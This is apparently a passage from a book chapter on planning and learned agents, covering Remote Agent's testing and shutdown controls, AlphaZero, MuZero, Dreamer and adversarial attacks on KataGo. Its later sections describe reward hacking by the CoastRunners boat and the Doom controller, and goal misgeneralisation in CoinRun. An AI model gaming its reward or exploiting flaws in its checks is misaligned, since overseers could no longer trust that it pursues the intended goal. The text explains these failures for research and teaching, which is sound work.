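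The engineers also found that a logically correct description of the spacecraft could make the search very inefficient. They added variables to the model purely to steer the search, which made the model fragile. This reduces the advantage of a readable model. A reader can see from the thrusting rule that no valid plan will fire the engine during a turn, but can't tell from the rules whether the planner will find a plan in time.

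### Testing the planner

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) distinguishes two ways the planner could fail. It could run out of time without finding a plan, which is easy to detect, or it could produce an incorrect plan.

Checking plans only against the planner's own model would not reveal a mistake in that model, so the team wrote a short, separate set of requirements. Spacecraft engineers reviewed these in English, and a program tested each plan against versions written in first-order logic, a formal language that can express rules such as "for every token of this kind, there is a token of that kind at the same time". The program also translated the model's own rules into logic and checked the plans against those, in case the planner had failed to enforce them.

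The team then had to choose the inputs. They described each input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the health of the camera and the length of a turn, and picked two to ten values for each parameter. Even these few values allow about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur in flight.

All-pairs testing instead covers every combination of two values. Three switches, for instance, have eight possible settings, but four tests include every pair: one with all three switches on, and one for each switch on by itself. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 or more. But each test differs from the normal case in several ways at once, which makes failures hard to trace. The team therefore added an all-values set, in which each test changed one value in a standard case that already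 worked.

The paper gives a total of 289 tests, but the sets it lists add up to 267: 126 for all pairs, 119 for all values and 22 for the planner's interfaces. The difference is also 22, so the total may count the interface tests twice. (Bernard and colleagues give about 269.) One round of testing took roughly six work-weeks. Running the tests accounted for only a tenth of a week of that, while updating and debugging them after changes to the model and other inputs took three weeks. The tests found the following faults:

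| Type of fault | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Both sets together | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 42 | 9 |
| Interfaces with other software | 25 | 3 | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 129 | 64 |

The two sets found 88% of the faults in the first two rows and about half of those in the other two. These are percentages of the faults found by any method, so they don't show how many were never found. Smith and colleagues report that they had no measure of how much of the planner's behaviour the tests covered, and knew of none for planners in general. A tester had picked many of the parameter values by intuition. The requirements might have been incomplete, or the English versions that the engineers approved might not have matched the logic.

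One fault appeared only for certain combinations of three values: the time the engine took to start, the time until the next session of navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs testing can easily miss a fault that depends on three values, and the team found this one by chance.

### A late change of schedule

In March 1999, two months before the flight, the mission's managers decided that Remote Agent must not switch off the camera, because they worried about thermal effects. They also cut the thrusting from about four days to 12 hours. The team had built its tests around a six-day schedule and had to compress it into two days. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the old schedule had slack between activities. Without that slack, the planner sometimes kept searching until its time ran out. The tests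 had also assumed that the spacecraft's turns took at most 20 minutes, but they could take over an hour. In most of the new failures, the planner was working correctly but could not find a plan quickly enough.

There was no time to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on cases where a fault forced the planner to restart partway through. They used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests around them. The tests exposed two more faults and indicated that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of possible starting times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure for that case. Having a hand-written model helped because people who understood its rules could work out where the planner's behaviour was likely to change, and test there.

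### The flight

The two-day run began on the morning of Monday 17 May. Soon afterwards, telemetry showed the planner trying and abandoning far more options than it had in a ground test the day before, although the team believed the conditions were practically identical. The team later traced the discrepancy to a file of asteroids that differed between the spacecraft and the ground. The planner had been solving a slightly different problem, and its plan was correct.

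Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrust autonomous spacecraft. They argue that the team didn't need to have tested the planner on that exact combination of pictures, because it had tested how the planner planned each one. That is reasonable up to a point, but the fault that depended on three values arose from a combination of things that were each harmless alone.

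The team then simulated a fault by feeding Remote Agent false readings that the camera's switch was stuck on. When Remote Agent's attempted repairs failed, its planner produced a new plan that left the camera on. The planner showed no faults throughout the experiment, though it produced only a handful of plans.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger and Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers sent it direct commands to gather information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met.

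### The deadlock

The executive consisted of several threads, parts of a program that run side by side. Two of them had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. Programmers usually prevent it with a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, but Remote Agent's programmers had left one out.

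NASA researchers had found an equivalent mistake two years earlier, in another part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how it arose there:

1. A monitoring thread checks some counters to see whether anything has changed. Nothing has, so it prepares to sleep until a signal wakes it.
2. Before it falls asleep, a change occurs, which raises a counter and sends the signal.
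3. The signal has no effect, because the monitoring thread is still awake. The thread then goes to sleep and misses the change.

The cure is to put the check and the start of the sleep in one critical section, so that nothing can happen between them.

Tests rarely catch such an error because it occurs only if the signal arrives within a very short interval. The researchers caught it with SPIN, a model checker, which checks every possible order of the threads' steps. This is feasible only for a fairly small system, so they first reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model. That took about 12 person-weeks, after which each check ran in 20 seconds or less. They found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have revealed them. Havelund, Lowry and Penix later published the analysis in a software-engineering journal as *Formal analysis of a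 space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001).

But the analysis covered only part of the executive, and the official qualification for flight relied on conventional tests. More than 300 hours of system tests never triggered the error that occurred in flight. After the flight, a group that had no contact with the debugging team found the error quickly by inspecting the code and running a model checker on the part that looked suspicious. Model checking can also miss errors, and the researchers note that they could have left some out when they informally simplified the code in 1997.

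The deadlock that stopped the first run came from an error in the executive's general-purpose code, not from a wrong description of the spacecraft. The team had concentrated its tests on the hand-written models, which was reasonable, since about 45% of the problem reports on the planner concerned its model and fewer than 10% concerned its engine. A proof that a planner is sound doesn't cover the program that carries out its plans, and formal guarantees around trained agents are likewise limited to the parts that someone has modelled.

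### Stopping and correcting Remote Agent

Ground controllers and the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could each shut Remote Agent down with a single command. Nayak and colleagues report that this tight control was important in convincing the mission's managers that they could easily take the spacecraft back. The team had set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly sooner than the fault-protection software did. If Remote Agent didn't resolve a fault quickly enough, the software would shut it down and deal with the fault.

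The team identified the cause of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon. Overnight, they spent about ten hours designing and testing a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, with engine thrusting, three simulated faults and two plans in succession. They also wrote a fix for the code. On Wednesday, the managers accepted the scenario but rejected the fix because it had not been tested enough. Remote Agent flew again on Friday 21 May with the error still in its code. The team judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and had a procedure ready in case it did.

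The second run had a different problem. A message about the state of the engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of that state became wrong. The error did no harm, and the run met all the remaining objectives. But even a perfect model can't prevent this kind of error, because a planner also needs to know the current state of the world.

The new scenario shows how quickly people can redirect a planner by changing its goals. Changing the model or the code was much harder. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve each change, and it rejected 18 of the 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Every change required another round of tests, and the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. The board often preferred to leave a known fault alone and restrict the scenario so that the fault would not matter.

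Bernard and colleagues found that the models' readable form helped them make correct changes, but that parts of a model could still interact in unexpected ways, partly because people had written them under conflicting, unstated assumptions. Goals were also difficult to write. Only one or two people on the team could put them into the form Remote Agent needed, a task the report calls a "black art".

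Remote Agent had several models of the same spacecraft. Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues explain in *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution* that the planner, the executive and the diagnosis program each used a different language, which made it difficult to validate all the models and ensure that they didn't conflict. They propose a successor in which planning and execution share one model.

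Remote Agent cost $8 million to develop between 1995 and 1999. In February 2000, Bernard and colleagues listed prototypes that NASA groups were building with it for planetary rovers, propellant production on Mars and life-support systems. NASA also planned to fly an improved Livingstone on two experimental vehicles, the X-34 and the X-37. The team was working with verification researchers on ways to prove that certain Remote Agent models could never recommend undesired behaviour.

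## AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo: rules given, rules learned and judgement learned

Remote Agent's engineers wrote a model of the spacecraft, and they also wrote rules to guide the planner's search through it. Board games separate these two ingredients neatly. The rules of chess give the exact result of every move, but no computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game. A program therefore also needs judgement, meaning an estimate of who is likely to win from a position where its search has stopped. Both the rules and the judgement can come from people or from learning:

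| Program | Source of the rules used in the search | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 (chess) | People | People, with some automatic tuning |
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go) | People | Learning |
| MuZero (the same games and Atari) | Learning | Learning |
| KataGo (Go) | People | Learning, with some hand-made inputs |

In all four, people supplied the standard of success, which is to win or to score points.

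### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts AlphaZero with Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. Stockfish scored a position by a weighted sum of features that its programmers had chosen, such as the pieces left, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The network starts with random weights and learns only from games that AlphaZero plays against itself.

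To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In training it runs 800 simulations per move, and each one has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search goes down the tree, using a formula to select a move at each position.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and gets move probabilities and a value from the network.
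3. It adds this value to the running average of every move on the path and counts one more visit for each.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection formula for MuZero, whose search is very similar. At state s, the search takes the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

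Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after move a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N(s) is the total visits to all moves from s. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

Suppose that after 100 visits the leading move has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.60. Its score is 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. Another move has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because having so few visits gives it a larger bonus. If its average stays at 0.50, a few more visits will shrink the bonus and the search will return to the first move.

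A third move, with a probability of 0.001 and no visits, starts with an average of 0. Even after 800 visits to other moves, its score is only about 0.04, so the search will not have tried it. If the network gives a good move too low a probability, the search can miss it. During training, AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the move probabilities in the current position, for the same reason that the delivery robot sometimes needed to take a random action.

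The search also produces the training data. If three moves received 600, 150 and 50 of the 800 visits, the search probabilities π are 75%, 19% and 6%. AlphaZero picks its move at random with these probabilities, and continues in the same way to the end of the game, when the rules give a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

ℓ = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖².

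The first term is large when the network's value v was far from the game's result. The second is large when the network gave low probabilities p to the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, so the network learns to approximate in one step what the search found with 800 simulations. The next search then starts from a better network. Geffner describes this loop when he calls AlphaZero a learner with a planner as its teacher.

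The chess version of AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish with a minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72 while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, by 90 games to 8 with two draws, and an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 to 40.

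Silver and colleagues suggest one reason why a learned judgement works well with this kind of search. Traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass the value of a single final position back to the current one, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. But averaging doesn't help if the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, as KataGo turned out to do.

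### MuZero

Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the rules from the search and let the program learn a replacement. MuZero's model consists of three functions, all parts of one neural network:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). For Go, the observations are the last eight board positions.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
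- The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The search needs nothing else. Where AlphaZero would use the rules to work out the position after a move, MuZero applies g.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played. It encodes the first position with h, applies g to the next five moves of the game, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened:

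ℓ = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + λ‖θ‖².

The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and move probabilities. The actual reward is u, π is again the move probabilities from the search, and z is the final result in a board game. In Atari games, which can last half an hour, z is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

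No term in MuZero's training loss compares the hidden state with the real board. MuZero can therefore discard any detail that doesn't help it predict reward, value or moves, and we can't expect to recover a chess position from its hidden state. This makes learning more efficient, but it can make side effects harder to avoid. If the delivery robot learned a model this way and its reward ignored the vase, nothing in the training would lead the model to represent the vase. If the model left it out, Klassen and colleagues' methods for avoiding side effects couldn't account for damage to it.

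MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position and considers only those, so it isn't quite true that it plays without knowing the rules. Deeper in the search, it can consider illegal moves or play on after checkmate. The network soon learns to give illegal moves very low probabilities, since they never occur in its games. A classical planner's action model, by contrast, uses preconditions to exclude illegal moves altogether.

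Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, while using a smaller network at each step of the search. In Go, it also kept getting stronger as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the true rules.

MuZero also set a record on 57 Atari games, with a median score of about 20 times a human tester's. Searching during play helped much less in these games. Performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with only one, when it relies entirely on the network's first choice. Search still helped the network learn. When the researchers trained a comparable network on the game Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.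 A network can even learn to plan internally when its designers give it no model or search, as happened with an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it predicts the right total reward for any sequence of actions. Such a model can ignore the details of the board and still be good enough for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that, under a mild smoothness assumption, reducing a version of MuZero's loss also reduces the model's error in predicting total reward. But the proof concerns the policy that produced the training games, and planning is useful mainly when it finds a better policy.

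In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far MuZero's learned model can be trusted on actions that the agent's own policy would be unlikely to choose. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then took situations that the agents met, listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions, and compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the true total.

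The model was most accurate for the sequences the agent was most likely to choose, and its errors grew as the sequences became less likely. Even for the agent's own policy, predictions were very accurate only over short horizons. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors in evaluating the policies the same agents adopted later. An agent with such a model has trouble improving by planning, because the model may not predict a higher value for a better policy.

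To see how much this matters, He and colleagues made the search treat all actions as equally likely at the start, so the network's probabilities could no longer guide it. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. This unguided search worked well with the true dynamics, but with the learned model it did much worse at balancing the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks.

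Besides speeding up the search, the probabilities P(s, a) in the selection formula thus keep it close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate. When the researchers restored the probabilities, planning with the learned model improved slightly on the network's first choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not at all in Breakout.

The study used small tasks and did not cover board games, where MuZero benefited from much longer searches. The two findings are compatible because in Go the network's probabilities and values guided the search. A learned model can be excellent for choosing between moves that a strong player would consider, but poor at predicting the results of a very different action. Someone who wants to check whether an unusual action is safe needs what Baltieri and colleagues call an environment model, which can predict those results.

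### Policies trained inside a learned model

MuZero uses its model to look ahead before each move. Other agents train a policy on experience generated by the model, and the policy then acts in the real environment without looking ahead. Such a policy may learn actions that score well in the model only because the model is wrong, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely in such an environment. *World Models*, a longer version of the paper, describes in detail how the agent cheated. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, which the agent has to dodge for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps (about a minute). Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and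 whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller on these predictions.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could also make fireballs disappear as they formed by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in the real game. The model had been trained on random play, and the controller's movements led to situations far from that data, where the model was wrong. The controller also had access to the model's internal state, which made these errors easier to find.

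The remedy was to make the predictions more random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the imagined game varies, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average survival in the model (time steps) | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
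| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A controller that moved at random survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made tricks that exploited the model's flaws unreliable and forced the controller to learn to dodge, but too much randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from. The researchers couldn't tell from scores in the model which temperature was best, so they tested the controllers in the real game, which is harmless in Doom but may not be for a robot.

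A classical planner can also exploit gaps in its model, but an engineer can close such a gap by adding a line to the model. A neural network's errors can't be fixed this way because they aren't located in any one place, and a policy that trains on millions of imagined steps has many chances to exploit them.

#### Dreamer

The Dreamer programs are the best-known programs that build on this idea. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three networks. The world model compresses what the agent sees and predicts the next compressed state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Unlike MuZero's model, it is also trained to reconstruct the original image, which encourages it to retain details that don't affect the reward. The critic estimates the value of each state, and the actor chooses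 actions.

The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps that start from situations the agent has encountered. The critic estimates the rewards that would follow the sixteenth step. The agent also keeps acting in the real environment, and the world model keeps learning from the results. If the actor learns a trick that works only in the model, it will soon try it in the real environment, and the failure becomes training data. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised programs on over 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, a task with many steps and few rewards along the way.

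Dreamer 4 trains without this source of correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted a method suited to robots, because letting a half-trained policy control a robot can be dangerous. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acted in the game during training. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. People had defined 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items, but a network predicted the rewards in this last stage. The policy could therefore have exploited errors in the predicted rewards as well as in the world model.

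Several design choices reduce the risk. Imagined sequences start from recorded situations, and training penalizes the policy for straying from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated the players. Much like the move probabilities in MuZero's search, this penalty keeps the policy in the region that the data covers, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. The researchers also trained the world model on ordinary play, without the extra successful clips that the policy learned from, because those clips might have made the model predict success too often.

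Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on a general vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but no program had previously learned to find one from recordings alone.

In a separate test of the world model, a person played inside it and could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They could complete only five in the best rival model, which tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But the model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. It can predict the next few seconds of ordinary play very well, but it can't guarantee that an object stays the same,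 as a single line of PDDL would.

### KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and searches with the exact rules. It has been the strongest publicly available Go program for years. It still fails despite having an exact model of the game, which suggests that wrong world models are not the main cause of failures in learned agents.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but couldn't see the network's weights. The adversaries found KataGo's weaknesses but never became good at Go, and amateurs beat them easily.

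The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Human players would have agreed that the stones were lost and removed them, but the computer rules that KataGo trained under count them, so the adversary had more points.

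The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played normal Go about as well as before.

So they trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much deeper flaw. In Go, a group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

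This adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits (simulations per move), where KataGo is already much stronger than any human, the adversary won 95.7% of games. Against the original KataGo it won 97.3% at the same setting, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

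#### Why exact rules were not enough

The rules gave KataGo's search the correct result of every move it examined. The error was in the network's judgement of the positions where the search stopped. A bad heuristic does less harm in a classical planner, which still checks the complete plan against its model. In Go, a search can almost never reach the end of the game, so the learned judgement replaces the rest of the search and nothing checks it. More visits help because they let the search look further ahead before it stops, but the improvement is slow.

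KataGo's judgement was probably wrong because it had learned by playing itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that playing against an identical opponent discourages exploration and lets a mistaken way of assessing groups go uncorrected. KataGo never learned to defend rings because no copy of it tried to capture them. The delivery robot kept breaking vases for a similar reason.

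#### The attempted fixes

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. In the other, they used a different type of neural network, in case the original type was bad at recognising rings.

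| Fix | Effect on the earlier attack | Result of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Adversary won 0 of 1,000 games | Ring attack won 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | Won 0 of 50 at 32 visits | Retrained ring attack won 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 |
| The same, December 2023 | Defended well against the original attack | Ring attack won 65% at 4,096 visits; a different attack won 91% at 512 |
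| The same, May 2024 | Developer had added both of those attacks to the training | Larger ring won 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat each round's adversary over 95% of the time at 256 visits | Last adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits; a newly trained one won 81% at 512 |
| New type of network | Aimed at the ring weakness itself | Ring attacks still beat it |

Every training-based fix worked against the attacks in the training data but failed against a variation. To a human, the variations look like the same trick with a ring of a different size or with other stones inside it, and none is harder to defend against than the rest. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise the examples it was trained on without learning the general idea. Training the new adversary in the nine-round experiment took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

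The different attack in the December 2023 row shows that KataGo can misjudge the consequences of a rule it has been given. The attack depends on superko, which forbids a player from recreating an earlier position. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets it take two stones and then can't recapture, because superko forbids the move. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

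The defences made attacks take more computation and win less often, especially when KataGo searched longer. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks impractical to find. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. So far, the only fix to completely stop the attack it targeted has been the hand-written ban on early passing, which worked because someone could state exactly which move to forbid and when. A similar rule for defending a ring would be hard to write, because that defence depends on the whole position.

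### Sutton's case for learning, and a reply

Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that efforts to build human knowledge into AI systems lose out in the long run. Over 70 years of research, he writes, researchers repeatedly put their own understanding of a problem into a program, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and eventually a general method that could use more computing power overtook the hand-built one. Such methods have a lasting advantage because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names learning and search as the two methods of this kind, so his argument counts against a planner's hand-written heuristics and, potentially, its hand-written action models, but not against its search.

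AlphaZero and MuZero are very strong evidence for his view. Programmers had refined hand-built chess judgement for decades, and AlphaZero surpassed it within hours. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful heuristics for Go, so the knowledge had to come from learning. AlphaZero learned three different games, whereas earlier champions had each needed their own design. MuZero was not given the rules either, and it played at least as well.

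Silver, who worked on both programs, and Sutton extended the argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They claim that AI systems trained on human data will be limited by what people already know, and that the next advances will come from agents that learn mainly from their own actions over months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They also see a safety advantage, because an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and people's feedback can gradually correct its reward. But they acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

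The evidence from games supports Sutton on what performs best as computing power grows. But KataGo's record shows that excellent average performance doesn't guarantee reliability. Trained by self-play, it beats every human professional, yet it misses a trap that an amateur can learn to see. The passing ban was the kind of patch Sutton warns about, since it stopped one attack and the next adversary got around it. But the fixes that relied on learning did no better at stopping new attacks, and they didn't fully stop the old ones.

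Board games also suit learning by trial and error unusually well. Their rules define success completely, and a lost game harms no one, so AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours. NASA could not have let Remote Agent learn by losing even one spacecraft. Training in a simulator avoids such losses, but someone has to write the simulator or train it from data, and a policy may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

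## CoastRunners and CoinRun: what reward and experience leave open

Outside board games, designers usually have to pick something measurable that they hope will stand in for success. Two video games show different ways this can go wrong. In CoastRunners, a boat race, the reward favoured behaviour that nobody wanted, an error known as reward misspecification. In CoinRun, a running and jumping game, the reward was right, but the agent showed what is known as goal misgeneralisation, learning to pursue something else that had always coincided with the reward in training.

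### CoastRunners: a reward for the wrong thing

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who play CoastRunners generally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a player's score would reflect how well the player raced.

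The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the race. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

The agent played very well by its only standard, which was points. If the course had 40 targets worth one point each (the real numbers may differ), a boat that circled the lagoon 14 times and hit three targets per lap would score 42 points. That is more than the whole course offers, and the boat could keep circling. A better learning algorithm would only have found the lagoon sooner.

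DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps. (In OpenAI's account the points came with the game, but the effect is the same.) Shaping can change which policy is best, unless the designer derives the extra rewards from a potential, Φ. This is a number for each state, such as the boat's distance along the course. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

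F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. Only the two ends of the route count. With γ = 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point has gained nothing, however many laps it has done. The designer still has to reward the finish itself, since the bonuses only make it easier to find.

Clark and Amodei also suggest having the agent imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race, or having people rate its races. They think a very small number of ratings might have stopped the circling. An agent could also infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but they admit that this could fail too. If most racing games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, the agent might learn that it matters little on a real road as well.

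Exploiting a flawed reward is commonly called reward hacking. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, applies the term when pursuing a stand-in reward seems reasonable within a familiar range of behaviour, but an agent that pursues it beyond that range does worse at the true objective. For example, a high score may well indicate good racing among people who race normally, but it doesn't in the lagoon. Laidlaw's remedy is to let the agent pursue the reward while keeping its behaviour close to the familiar range, much as Dreamer 4's training penalised its policy for straying from human play.

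### CoinRun: the right reward and too little variety

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. A program can generate as many levels as the designers want. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

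Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, next to a wall. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. They then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

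The failure rate is hard to measure because an agent heading for the end of a level will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than the invisible one, so the real coin may have influenced them somewhat.

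#### Why training could not separate the two aims

Let R be the intended reward, which the agent receives for touching the coin, and let R′ be an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level.

1. In every training level, the coin is at the end. A run that earns R therefore earns R′ as well, and a run that misses one misses both.
2. The learning algorithm works from what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it received. All of these would have been the same if the designers had written R′.
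3. Nothing in training can therefore favour one aim over the other. The outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn.
4. "Move right" is a simple rule that works almost everywhere in a level. Learning to recognise the coin as well would not have raised the agent's score.

The agent kept its skill because the obstacles varied during training and the test levels had the same kinds of obstacles. Memorising one sequence of jumps would have killed it in the next level, so the agent had to learn to jump and dodge in general. Those skills are equally useful for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level, so training determined how the agent moved much more tightly than where it was heading.

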